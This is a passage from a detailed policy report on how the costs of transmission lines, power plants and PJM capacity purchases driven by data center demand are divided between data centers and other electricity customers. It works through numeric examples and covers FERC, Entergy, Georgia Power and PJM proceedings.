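| Never opens, cost recovery agreement for 200 MW at the zone's rate | 20.6 | 12.3 | 3.1 |
| Never opens, cost recovery agreement for the full cost of the lines | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |

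The state tariff does not help the cooperative, whose members still owe $7.2 million. The Kansas commission described the same problem on a larger scale. Its plan for large loads protects Kansas customers from the transmission costs of Kansas data centers, but not from the cost of regional lines that planners justified by data centers elsewhere that are never built.

FERC's order can support either of the last two rows. Under the order, the contribution should be commensurate with the cost of the service, including upgrades, and the minimum should also depend on the megawatts requested. At the zone's average rate, 200 MW brings in $20.6 million, well short of $36 million. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel has asked FERC to clarify what data centers would have to pay and to require utilities to credit the money promptly to the customers who bore the cost.

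Its main objection is that other customers pay even when nothing goes wrong. If the minimum follows the zone's rate, the agreement charges the data center the same amount whether or not it is present, and other customers still pay $15.4 million. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states complained in July that the PJM order does not address how operators divide the cost of network upgrades. FERC had said that it did not mean to question existing regional methods of dividing costs. The Maryland office is contesting PJM's regional division in a separate complaint.

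FERC argues that better information would let states charge the data center for the costs it causes. In the example, the state commission could use that information to shift the utility's $12.3 million to the data center. It could not shift the cooperative's $3.1 million, because states cannot move charges between transmission customers, let alone across a state line. The Maryland office adds that some states may lack clear legal authority even to shift the utility's costs. So the rules leave a gap, but a state that uses its powers can make it much smaller than 42%.

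Commissioner Lindsay See suggested ways to narrow it further. *Commissioner See's Remarks* (See, 2026) mentions alternative ways of allocating costs, "direct assignment in appropriate cases", and alternative transmission technologies that could reduce the cost of the upgrades.

### The operators' answers and two disputed agreements

FERC extended the deadline, and the operators filed in mid-November. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes sweeping changes to their tariffs. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, while others concentrated on flexible demand, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency. Studying a power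 plant and a nearby data center together can reduce the number of new lines needed, but it does not determine who pays for the lines that are still needed. Comments on the filings are due by December 15.

Some utilities have written their own terms. Duke Energy Carolinas runs its own grid, so the June orders do not bind it, but it proposed transmission rules to protect its customers from the cost of large loads. FERC approved them on October 9. Howland (2026), in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*, reports that Commissioner David Rosner called the rules "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections" but said that consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" and that FERC might have to do more.

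In Wisconsin the data center's owner is among the critics. American Transmission Company (ATC) owns the high-voltage lines in the eastern and central parts of the state. It and an affiliate, the utility Wisconsin Electric Power, wrote a set of agreements covering the lines for a Microsoft campus, including a minimum transmission charge. Microsoft, which says it is "fully committed" to paying its infrastructure costs, complained to FERC that the two companies had negotiated without it. Utility Dive (2026) sets out its objections:

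- Nothing in the agreements stops the cost from reaching Wisconsin Electric's retail customers.
- Large customers could pay twice for the same facilities.
- The early termination fee would give ATC a windfall.
- ATC had not justified charging for construction work in progress, which would let it recover costs before the lines enter service.

Microsoft has an interest in paying less, but its first objection helps other customers. The minimum charge protects ATC and, through it, the other users of ATC's lines. Wisconsin Electric has to collect the money from someone, and a federal agreement between two affiliates does not by itself require Microsoft to pay. A retail tariff would have to do that. ATC and the utility say that their agreements prevent cost shifts and respond directly to FERC's concerns. Kiefer (2026) reports in *Microsoft challenges ATC plan for data center transmission costs*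 that the state commission called the agreements an improvement on past practice but "far from fully responsive", and that ratepayer advocates also found them inadequate. Microsoft has asked FERC to appoint a settlement judge.

Developers have a different complaint about agreements that utilities draft alone. PowerHouse Hillwood, which planned a data center in Illinois, is disputing the timing of a security deposit with ComEd, the Chicago utility. It says that ComEd asked FERC to cancel their transmission agreement and canceled a retail service agreement that was pending before the state commission. It argues that Exelon, ComEd's parent, varies the terms from one customer to another, and that without standard terms a utility can use its monopoly to kill a project. The standard agreement that FERC wants from PJM would help with this problem, regardless of its effect on households. It would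 also address an objection from public power utilities, which told FERC that they should not have to depend on agreements that transmission owners file voluntarily.

### Britain's choice to pool reinforcement

Britain has moved toward pooling the cost of network upgrades, which it calls reinforcement. Its local networks carry power at up to 132 kilovolts in England and Wales, enough for a large data center. Until April 2023, a new customer on these networks paid for its own connection and for a share of any reinforcement it triggered. Under new rules from the energy regulator, Ofgem, a customer that only consumes power pays for the connection, and the network company recovers the cost of reinforcement from all its users. Ofgem wanted to remove a barrier to electric vehicle chargers and heat pumps, whose owners could face a large bill because they were the first to exceed a local limit.

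Under the British rule, a customer pays only the reinforcement costs above £1,720 per kilovolt-ampere (about one kilowatt for a data center) of requested capacity. A 100 MW data center that needs £120 million of reinforcement would pay none of it, and one that needs £200 million would pay £28 million. On the high-voltage transmission system, a customer likewise pays for the equipment that only it uses, while general charges cover the wider reinforcement.

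Ofgem's approach keeps an eleventh customer from having to pay for a new line because ten others used up the old one. But it gives a data center little reason to choose a site where the grid has spare capacity, since the ceiling is high enough that others pay most of the cost of a bad location. Under the Energy Department's proposal, the same data center would have paid the full £120 million or £200 million.

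## Paying for power plants that a utility builds itself

A data center also needs power plants, which can cost more than the power lines that serve it. Where a utility owns its plants, as in Louisiana and Georgia, the state commission decides whether to approve each one before construction. The commission has to protect other customers at that stage, because a utility that builds an approved plant with reasonable care can generally recover the cost from them.

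### From approval to the monthly bill

The utility first has to show that it needs the plant by comparing its forecast peak, plus a reserve margin, with the capacity it already has. Suppose a utility owns 10,500 MW and forecasts a peak of 10,000 MW, of which 1,400 MW is data centers. With a 15% reserve it needs 11,500 MW, so it is 1,000 MW short. Without the data centers it would need only 9,890 MW, which would leave 610 MW to spare and no need for the new plant.

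The utility then asks the commission for a certificate that the plant serves the public interest. Many states require the utility to seek bids first, so the commission can compare the utility's plant with offers from other companies. Commissions can waive the bidding and have done so for data centers that want power quickly.

During construction, the utility usually adds its financing costs to the price of the plant. On a $1 billion plant that takes three years to build, an 8% financing rate adds about $120 million. Once the plant is running, its cost enters the rate base, customers pay for it over decades, and the commission reviews whether the utility spent the money prudently.

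### A 30-year plant and a 15-year contract

Gas plants often last more than 30 or even 40 years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Wants to Fast-Track Gas Plants for Meta Data Center*. Data centers sign contracts for 10 to 20 years, so part of a plant's cost is still in the rate base when the contract ends. Entergy Louisiana estimates that the three plants it is building to serve Meta will cost $3.2 billion, and the table shows how much of that would remain.

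| Length of contract | Unpaid balance, 30-year plant | Unpaid balance, 40-year plant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $2.1 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 15 years | $1.6 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 20 years | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion |

With a 30-year life and an 8% return, the plants cost $363 million in their first year and $235 million in their sixteenth, the first year after a 15-year contract. If the data center leaves then, other customers owe that $235 million, minus what the plants earn by selling power.

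Taking over the old plants isn't necessarily a loss for the other customers. If the utility would otherwise have to build new plants at the same price, those would cost $363 million in their first year. Taking over the old ones is cheaper as long as the other customers need at least about two-thirds of the capacity. Inflation in construction costs lowers that threshold, and expensive repairs raise it.

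Some contracts charge a level price, which spreads a plant's cost evenly over its life. For the $3.2 billion of plants, that is $284 million a year, $79 million less than the plants' first-year cost. After 15 years, the customer has paid off only about $0.8 billion, leaving $2.4 billion unpaid instead of $1.6 billion.

A commission could avoid the problem by having the utility depreciate the plants over the 15 years of the contract. The first-year charge would rise to $469 million, and no plant cost would be left to recover when the contract ended. The data center could fairly object that it had paid for plants that others would use for another 15 years or more. Exit fees and longer contract terms, which a later section covers, are more common compromises.

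### Overruns and fuel

The cost of a plant can also change after approval. If one of the three plants, at about $1.07 billion, runs 20% over budget, it costs another $24 million in its first year. The data center pays the overrun if its contract ties its charge to the plant's actual cost, but other customers pay if the utility fixed the charge from the estimate. A prudence review protects those customers only from costs caused by bad management, so the utility could normally still charge them for a general rise in turbine prices. In Louisiana, one of the Meta plants has gone over its original budget, as Hawkins (2026) reports in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*.

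Utilities usually recover fuel costs through a separate charge, set at the same average price per kWh for all customers. Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year with fuel at $25 per MWh, and a data center adds 5 TWh from new plants that burn $35 of fuel per MWh. The average rises to $28.33 per MWh, and the original customers pay $33 million more a year. If the new plants are more efficient than the old ones, the average falls and the original customers pay less. A commission can prevent either change by charging the data center for the fuel burned by the plants added to serve it.

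Gas prices are harder to deal with. IEEFA, a research group critical of fossil fuels, warns in *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) that Entergy's plans could push up gas prices for decades and require new pipelines. No contract between a utility and a data center covers increases in the market price of the gas that other customers use.

### Entergy Louisiana's plants for Meta

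In October 2024 Entergy Louisiana applied to build three gas plants for a data center that Laidley, a Meta subsidiary, planned in Richland Parish, a poor rural area in the northeast of the state. The plants have a capacity of 754 MW each, or 2,262 MW in total, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Two of the plants are in the parish and the third is near New Orleans.

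Entergy reached a settlement with the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association. The Louisiana consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, the Union of Concerned Scientists and industrial customers opposed the plan. The commission approved the settlement 4–1 on August 20, 2025, without waiting for a ruling from an administrative law judge. According to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025), Commissioner Foster Campbell based his motion largely on jobs in one of the state's poorest regions, along with the protections that staff had negotiated.

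Entergy Louisiana's (ELL's) *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) contains the terms for building power plants to serve Meta. The commission waived competitive bidding and found the decision to build prudent, but it will review the actual costs after construction. The plants are "system resources for all ELL customers", so their cost goes into the general rate base, and Meta's payments offset it. Meta pays directly for its own substations and the lines to them, while the cost of a 60-mile transmission line elsewhere in the region goes into general rates.

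The commission approved the plants without approving the contract that is supposed to pay for them, which Entergy submitted only as evidence of need. The settlement leaves open whether Entergy acted prudently in signing and managing the contract, so the commission can still hold Entergy's shareholders responsible if it is a bad one. The contract is largely confidential, and the Alliance argued that the commission might lack authority to enforce it, according to News From The States' *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval massive Meta power project*.

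Some of Entergy's revenue from Meta will go into a reserve, which Entergy will use over time to offset the cost of the plants in its rates. If the reserve runs out and Entergy's earnings fall short, Entergy may ask the commission to let it recover the shortfall dollar for dollar. This is the clearest way the cost could reach other customers. The Lens, a New Orleans news site, reported that Entergy told commissioners residential bills would rise by only a dollar.

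Lane Sisung, the staff's consultant, said that Meta covers 100% of the cost of the three turbines. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn't Want Louisianans to Know* puts Meta's share at a "substantial portion" of the $3.2 billion, and only if Meta signs a second 15-year contract running to 2056. Both could be right if Sisung meant the cost in each year of the first contract, since 15 years of full payments would still leave about half the investment unpaid.

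If Meta leaves early, it owes a termination fee, backed by guarantees from its parent company. Entergy must then try to sell the surplus capacity and ask the commission how to use the fee. If Meta stays for 15 years and doesn't renew, it owes nothing further for the plants. According to BIZ Magazine, Entergy's Larry Hand told commissioners that the utility would then have "a gift paid for by Meta" because the plants could replace aging ones in 2041.

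Entergy's resource plan supports part of this argument. It already included two new combined-cycle plants, the same type as Meta's, for 2041 and 2044, and two smaller turbines for 2042 and 2043. The Meta plants could replace these, though there might be a surplus for the first few years. But "gift" overstates the benefit, since customers would be taking over plants that are only half paid off. Under the settlement, Entergy has to tell the commission whether Meta is renewing before it proposes any new plant that depends on Meta's decision.

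Commissioner Davante Lewis, who cast the only dissenting vote, said the settlement didn't do enough to protect customers from the project's financial risks (E&E News' *Louisiana bets big on Meta, approving major gas power expansion* covers the vote).

### Seven more plants and a purchase in Texas

In March 2026 Entergy applied for seven more gas plants, with 5,200 MW of capacity, to serve a second Meta data center next to the first. It used a new fast-track procedure, the Lightning Initiative, and the commission has scheduled a vote for December 16. Entergy Louisiana's president, Phillip May, said Meta would cover all the costs and the project would save other customers $2 billion (Development Docket, 2026). The contracts for all ten plants last 15 to 20 years, according to Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026). Three groups have sued to stop the commission from using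 the fast track, which they say it adopted without telling the public (Hawkins, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas plants*, 2026).

The argument that the new plants could replace old ones in the 2040s is much weaker for ten plants than for three. Entergy's plan called for four new generators in that decade, and the ten Meta plants total about 7,500 MW. If Meta left, other customers could not use most of that capacity unless demand in Louisiana grew a great deal.

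Entergy also wants to buy Cottonwood, an existing 1,263 MW gas plant in Texas that it did not assign to Meta, to cover a shortage it expects in the next few years. May said that "no single customer is driving this acquisition" and pointed to a 2023 plan that projected a shortage from 2027. Sisung agreed that Entergy would need more power eventually, but testified that the timing and size of Meta's demand were the main reasons for the near-term shortage. Even if Meta pays for the plants built for it, it can use up the system's spare capacity sooner and leave all customers to pay for replacing that capacity.

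On December 4 the parties filed a settlement, which Mckendry (2026) describes in *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*. Meta's first subsidiary would pay $238 million toward Westlake, another Entergy plant, reducing the investment on which Entergy earns a return from other customers. The seller of Cottonwood would cut its price by $100 million but recover $93 million by charging more for equipment for the second data center. Meta's other subsidiary would pay for that equipment through its bills. These terms would hold even if the commission rejects the seven plants.

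The purchase would still add $3.60 a month to a typical household bill in the first year, down from $7.27 in Entergy's original proposal. Sisung expects the cost to fall to 84 cents a month for a household using 1,000 kWh once Westlake opens, which Entergy projects for October 2030. He also expects Entergy to have surplus capacity in the first years, although delays at other projects have strengthened its case for buying the plant.

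### Georgia Power's expansion

On December 19, 2025, Georgia's commission unanimously authorized Georgia Power to add a 9,885 MW portfolio, most of it gas, to serve many customers. At Cappers' figure of $1 million to $3 million per MW, the portfolio would cost about $10 billion to $30 billion. The commission certified some of the resources under exceptions to its bidding rules.

Under an agreement Georgia Power reached with the commission's staff shortly before the vote, the company must file a rate case in 2028 that charges large loads enough to put "downward pressure of at least $8.50 per month" on the typical residential bill from 2029 through 2031, according to Perkins Coie's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion*. Georgia Power's *PSC approves savings for customers and energy demands* values the benefit at $556 million a year and describes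 it as a saving of about $102 a year for a household.

Opponents objected to the word "savings". The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Lame Duck Commission Sides with Georgia Power and Data Centers Over Families* cites a rough staff calculation that the new plants would also put at least $20 a month of upward pressure on bills. If that figure and the promised $8.50 in monthly savings are both right, bills would rise by at least $11.50 a month. Georgia Power would still have kept its promise, because the agreement sets a minimum for what large loads contribute but doesn't limit what households pay. The Alliance adds that the company's model charges new large loads for only part of the cost of the plants.

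Lawyers for the Southern Environmental Law Center asked for a 30-day delay and the calculations behind the agreement, so they could hold the company to its terms later. The chairman, Jason Shaw, refused, saying the commission already had the information it needed (Lake Oconee News' *Georgia Power wins approval for massive expansion*). Others wanted the vote to wait for newly elected commissioners, due to take office in January.

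The commission's staff first recommended "conditional certification", which would have tied approval of some of the plants to evidence that enough data centers were coming. Opponents preferred this, and pointed to earlier promises that customers would not pay for the expansion of the Vogtle nuclear plant. After the agreement, the staff's lawyer, Chris Collado, said the commission would have to watch the years 2029 to 2031 closely and act if needed, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Georgia regulators approve massive power grid expansion to serve data centers*.

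Conditions would have protected households from an overbuilt system, but waiting could have delayed the plants and left Georgia Power short of capacity if the customers came. So far the demand looks solid, since Georgia Power's 15 GW of committed load is well above the capacity approved. Because the plants serve many data centers, losing one data center would also do less damage than in Louisiana.

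The agreement's weakness is that its promise covers only three years, while the gas plants will still be in the rate base in the 2050s. It gives a household in 2035 no guarantee, and that household's bill will depend on what the large loads' contracts require and how the commission divides costs in later rate cases.

### Keeping the plant out of the general rate base

In Indiana, NiSource, the parent of Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO), set up a separate subsidiary called GenCo to build and own power plants for data centers. GenCo sells the power to NIPSCO, which resells it to the data center under a special contract. Indiana's utility commission approved the structure in September 2025. GenCo's first big customer was Amazon, for which it planned about 3 GW of gas plants and batteries.

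Under this structure, the plants never enter NIPSCO's rate base, so GenCo and ultimately its shareholders bear any cost overrun or unpaid balance. NIPSCO's other customers still face risk from the contract between the two affiliates. If NIPSCO agrees to buy GenCo's power for 20 years and the data center signs for 15, those customers could have to pay for the last five. If they need the plants in the 2040s, GenCo can charge the market price, whereas Entergy's customers would pay only the remaining cost of their plants.

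A utility can also match particular plants to one customer through a tariff. Under the Louisiana settlement, Entergy may acquire 1,500 MW of solar power, some of it with storage, and designate it for Meta. Under two of the tariff's pricing options, the customer pays a price based on the plants' lifetime cost and receives credit for the power's market value, so it bears the risk that the plants cost more than the power is worth. But Entergy calculates the price over 30 years for plants it owns, while subscriptions last only 10, 15 or 20 years. A customer can also leave early without penalty if it gives two years' notice.

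Suppose the solar power costs $50 per MWh and sells for $40. If 1,500 MW of panels run at 25% of capacity, they produce 3.3 TWh a year, and whoever holds the subscription loses $33 million. After Meta leaves, other customers take that loss, or the gain if the market price is above $50. Matching works better when another company owns the plant. In an agreement with Kairos Power and Google, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company that supplies about 150 local utilities, agreed to buy electricity from a small reactor that Kairos plans to build at Oak Ridge (TVA, 2025). If construction runs over budget, Kairos takes the loss first.

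TVA builds its own plants for most of its supply and relies on a special rate for data centers. Its board sets its rates without a state commission, and it has no shareholders. The data center rate took effect on October 1, 2026, and TVA expects it to raise data centers' bills by about 10%, phased in over three years (WTVC, 2026). The rate is meant to keep households and manufacturers from subsidizing data centers, according to T&D World's *TVA Creates New Data Center Rate to Protect Consumers, Boost Reliability*. In November, TVA announced a $1.7 billion data center deal under its new large-load tariff (DiGangi, 2026).

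A public authority has no profit motive to overbuild, and its board can raise the data center rate again if costs rise. But it has no shareholders, so only its customers and, as a last resort, the federal government can absorb the cost of a mistake. TVA is building 4,120 MW of new capacity and plans to spend more than $13 billion through fiscal 2029 (TVA (2026)). At Cappers' prices, $1.7 billion would pay for between 570 and 1,700 MW. TVA's households would have to cover the rest if the other data centers it expects didn't come.

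## Paying for power plants through a capacity market

In New Jersey, Maryland, Ohio and several other PJM states, independent companies rather than state commissions decide which power plants to build. These companies sell both electricity and capacity, which is a commitment to have a plant available when demand peaks. PJM's auction sets the price of capacity, which affects nearly every electric bill in the region.

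### How the auction sets one price

In July 2026 PJM bought capacity for the year from June 2028 to May 2029. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results. The process has five steps:

1. PJM forecasts the summer peak, which it put at about 166,000 MW, and adds a 20% reserve. The reserve covers plants that break down and, as PJM (2025) explains, errors in the forecast itself. PJM credits each plant only with the output it can count on in a shortage. A 1,000 MW plant of the type it uses as a reference counts as 790 MW. In these accredited megawatts, the region needed 156,013.
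2. PJM draws a demand curve, which sets the price it will pay for each quantity. The price is high when the region would fall short of its requirement, and it declines as the surplus grows. A higher forecast moves the whole curve toward larger quantities.
3. Owners offer their plants and name the lowest price they would accept. Most existing plants have to take part. PJM limits what they can ask when a few sellers could control the outcome, as they could in July.
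4. PJM accepts offers from the cheapest up until they meet the demand curve. The price at that point, $325 per MW per day in July, goes to every plant it accepted, including those that asked for much less.
5. PJM bills the load-serving entities (the utilities and retailers that supply customers) according to how much power their customers use at the peak, and they pass the charge on.

Because every plant gets the same price, a small increase in demand can be expensive for everyone. Suppose a region buys 130,000 MW and the last plant it needs asks $100 per MW per day. If data centers then add 5,000 MW and the next plants in line ask $200, every plant gets $200.

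| | Before data centers | With data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity bought | 130,000 MW | 135,000 MW |
| Price per MW per day | $100 | $200 |
| Data centers pay per year | none | $0.4 billion |
| Everyone else pays per year | $4.7 billion | $9.5 billion |

The data centers use 4% of the capacity and pay 4% of the cost, but the bill for everyone else doubles. The additional $4.7 billion goes to existing plants.

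Paying every owner the same price encourages them to bid their costs. If PJM instead paid each owner its own bid, owners would try to guess the highest bid that PJM would accept. A high price also encourages owners to keep old plants open and developers to build new ones, and the price should fall once new plants arrive.

The capacity market has attracted little new supply so far. New plants and upgrades supplied 525 MW in the July auction, down from 774 MW in the previous auction, although prices had been near record highs. At $325 per MW-day, they will earn about $62 million a year, out of $16.4 billion in total capacity payments.

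One reason is that PJM held this auction 23 months ahead instead of the usual three years, too late for most new plants. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the previous auction's shortage to data center growth combined with supply chain delays. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, adds that investors don't know how much data center demand to expect or what PJM's rules will be. Julia Hoos of the consulting firm Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

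### From the auction price to a household bill

The monthly charge is

household's demand at the system peak in kW × price per kW per day × days in the month

A price of $325 per MW per day is 32.5 cents per kW per day, so a household that draws 3 kW at the peak pays 3 × $0.325 × 30, or $29.25 a month. The 3 kW is an assumption. The monthly charge would be $19.50 at 2 kW and $48.75 at 5 kW.

| Year (June to May) | Price per MW per day | Total auction cost | Monthly charge at 3 kW |
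|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | $2.60 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $24.29 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $29.63 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $30.01 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $29.25 |

The big increase reached bills in June 2025. Customers now pay the 2026/27 price, so the July result will change their bills very little when it takes effect.

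The formula slightly overstates the charge because PJM requires only 0.94 accredited MW for each MW of peak demand. With that correction, the latest figure is about $27.50.

Averages across all customers are lower. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the cost of capacity at 0.36 cents per kWh in 2024 and 1.31 cents in 2025, or $3.25 and $11.78 a month for 900 kWh. The 2025 average includes five months at the old price, and by October the cost was 2.29 cents, or $20.58 for 900 kWh. A household usually pays more than the average per kWh because it uses more of its power at the peak, while a data center that runs around the clock pays less.

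Some customers avoid most of the increase. A utility that owns 1,000 MW of accredited capacity and needs 1,000 MW receives as much from the auction as it pays. That revenue can offset its customers' capacity charges if the commission credits it to them. PJM therefore notes that the $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers.

### The market monitor's estimates

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, estimates how much of these charges data centers caused. It reruns the auction with the same bids but without data centers in the demand forecast, then calculates the difference in total cost. It tests other inputs the same way. For example, its *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) reruns an auction with limits on the price.

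The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the July 2026 auction. Over four auctions, the figure is $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, including $23.1 billion from the first three.

| Year | Total cost | Cost due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
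| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| Four auctions | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

The share fell even though the forecast included more data center demand each time, from 7,927 MW for 2025/26 to 17,071 MW for 2027/28. It fell because PJM introduced a price cap with the 2026/27 auction. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand increases the shortage instead of the price.

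The monitor also publishes a narrower estimate that removes only unbuilt data centers from the forecast. Over the first three auctions, this estimate is $21.3 billion, compared with $23.1 billion for all data centers, because about 3,300 to 4,100 MW of existing data centers stay in the forecast. For 2027/28 alone, Utility Dive reports that unbuilt data centers account for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to all data centers.

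The split of costs between existing and planned data centers depends partly on the order in which the monitor removes them, so the calculation does not show that existing data centers cost the system almost nothing. The narrower count removes 13,018 MW of planned load, which is enough to pull the price well below the cap. Removing the 4,053 MW of existing load then makes little difference because supply is no longer tight. If the monitor removed the existing data centers first, the planned ones would still keep the market short, and the existing ones would again seem to add little cost.

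Data centers have cost customers $23.1 billion altogether. The $21.3 billion figure is more useful in a dispute over forecasts, since it is what customers pay because of projects that might not open. Some readers have confused both figures with the total cost of the auctions. The headline of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) says that forecasts of unbuilt data centers are costing customers $47 billion over three years, but $47.2 billion was the cost of all the capacity.

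Other customers don't bear the whole estimate either, because data centers pay capacity charges too. If all 17,071 MW of data centers in the 2027/28 forecast opened, they would pay roughly $1.9 billion of the $16.4 billion, and other customers would pay $14.5 billion. That is about $4.6 billion more than the $9.9 billion other customers would have paid without data centers, and it accounts for $9.50 of the $30 a month that the 3 kW household pays. If only the existing data centers were operating, they would pay about $0.5 billion, and other customers would pay about $6 billion more than without any data centers, unless PJM could resell the surplus capacity.

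### Testing the estimates

The monitor's method assumes that owners would have offered the same plants at the same prices if there had been no data centers. This is reasonable for a single auction, since few plants can open or close in two years, but it is less safe over four auctions. At lower prices, some owners would probably have closed old plants, reducing supply and making the price without data centers higher than the monitor calculates. Its estimate of the data centers' effect would then be too high.

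Bowring points out that data centers also raise energy and transmission prices, which the $29.4 billion estimate leaves out. Energy costs in PJM rose from $32.59 per MWh in 2024 to $49.28 in 2025, a larger increase in dollars than the rise in capacity costs. Weather and fuel prices affect energy costs too, so data centers' share of the increase is harder to isolate.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industries, blames PJM's own calculations. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and they argue that PJM undercounts the capacity of existing plants by about 4 GW. They say PJM's method gives too little credit for the extra power gas turbines produce in cold air and for the winter preparations plant owners have made since Storm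 Elliott in December 2022.

They estimate that a correct count would have saved customers $6.7 billion in the 2025/26 auction and $4.9 billion in 2026/27, or about $12 billion in total. PJM would have bought only 14 MW less in the 2025/26 auction, so nearly all of that year's saving comes from a lower price on every MW, a reduction of about $135 per MW per day on average.

The SemiAnalysis estimate conflicts with the monitor's less than it seems to. For 2025/26, the monitor attributes $9.3 billion to data centers and SemiAnalysis attributes $6.7 billion to the modeling. The total, $16 billion, is more than the $14.7 billion the auction cost. The two figures overlap because removing the data centers or counting more supply would have relieved the same shortage. Each figure measures what one change would have saved with everything else unchanged, so they can't be added together or used to divide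 the blame.

SemiAnalysis's explanation is weaker for the latest auction. PJM fell 6,831 MW short in July. Counting another 3,800 MW would still have left it about 3,000 MW short, and the price would probably still have been at the cap. PJM has also raised the credit it gives gas plants, which is partly why they offered 5,550 MW more in July than in the previous auction. But when plants get more credit, PJM's requirement in accredited MW rises too. It rose by 3,613 MW, and only about a third of that came from higher forecast demand.

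Boswall and colleagues' criticism of the auction's design applies whatever the right number is. They say PJM's is the only capacity market in the world that doesn't separate new plants from existing ones. The whole fleet therefore receives a price high enough to build a few new plants.

### The price cap

The price would have gone much higher without the cap. After the price jumped for 2025/26, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint against PJM. He and PJM then agreed on a cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175 for the next two auctions, and FERC (2025) accepted the limits that April.

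The limits were due to expire before the 2028/29 auction, and the monitor predicted that the effect of data centers would then increase sharply. FERC extended them in April 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). PJM had argued that prices within the limits were enough to signal a need for existing plants. FERC accepted the extension as a temporary measure while PJM works on larger reforms. A commissioner said PJM was in "a constant state of triage" in a statement that FERC (2026) published with the order.

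The monitor estimates that the cap reduced costs by $3.2 billion in the 2026/27 auction (Utility Dive) and by $9.9 billion in the next one. PJM reran the 2028/29 auction without the limits. The price was $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in ComEd's territory around Chicago, and the total cost rose by $13.3 billion. The 3 kW household would have paid about $50 a month instead of $29.

PJM would have bought only 77 MW more for that $13.3 billion, because owners had almost nothing else to offer. The best argument for the cap is that when supply can't respond in time, a higher price moves money from customers to existing plants and does little for reliability.

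The cap also hides some of the effect of data centers. In the monitor's rerun for 2028/29, the cost is $10.1 billion without data centers and would have been $29.7 billion with data centers and no cap. The difference is $19.6 billion, about three times the monitor's estimate of $6.3 billion.

The argument against the cap is that it discourages new plants. PJM acknowledges that a cap below its normal demand curve can reduce investment, but cautions that it doesn't know how owners would have bid without one. At $325, a plant of PJM's reference type earns about $94,000 a year for each MW of its full output. At Cappers' prices of $1 million to $3 million per MW, and 10.5 cents a year per dollar invested, the plant costs $105,000 to $315,000 per MW each year. The owner has to earn the rest by selling electricity. Without the cap, the plant would earn about $160,000 per MW each year, but the auction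 guarantees the price for only one year, and a lender wants to know what the plant will earn over the next fifteen.

Consumer advocates want FERC to delay the December auction, whose cap and floor would put the 3 kW household's charge between $16 and $30 a month from June 2029. *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes* (Howland, 2026) reports that Exelon instead asked FERC in November to order a "prompt" auction, held shortly before the year it covers. PJM would then know which data centers had opened, which would remove much of the dispute over forecasts. But nobody can build a power plant in a few months, so PJM would need another way to pay for new ones.

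### Buying capacity for data centers separately

Bowring proposes taking data centers out of the main auction. They would contract for their own generation, and PJM would hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that couldn't. In March, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Bowring says a separate auction is the only way to keep that promise in PJM.

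In the earlier example, a separate auction would leave other customers' cost at $4.7 billion. If the data centers paid $555 per MW per day for their 5,000 MW, they would owe $1.0 billion, and the total would be $5.8 billion instead of $9.9 billion. But this works only if data centers must buy new capacity. If they could contract with existing plants, those plants would leave the main auction, and the price there would rise for everyone else.

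PJM chose a narrower version, the backstop, which it filed with FERC on July 31. This one-time purchase would fill the 6,831 MW shortage from the July auction. PJM would sign contracts with new plants for up to 15 years and pay an average of no more than $555 per MW per day, almost exactly the price in its rerun without a cap. It would subtract any new capacity that data centers arranged privately from the amount it buys. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Fact Sheet* (2026) says offers would rank higher if the plant could start sooner and cost less.

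At that ceiling, all 6,831 MW would cost $1.4 billion a year, or about $21 billion over 15 years. The annual cost is far below the $13.3 billion that removing the cap would have added, because only the new plants get the high price. The disadvantage is that the contracts could run until 2043 whether or not the data centers stay.

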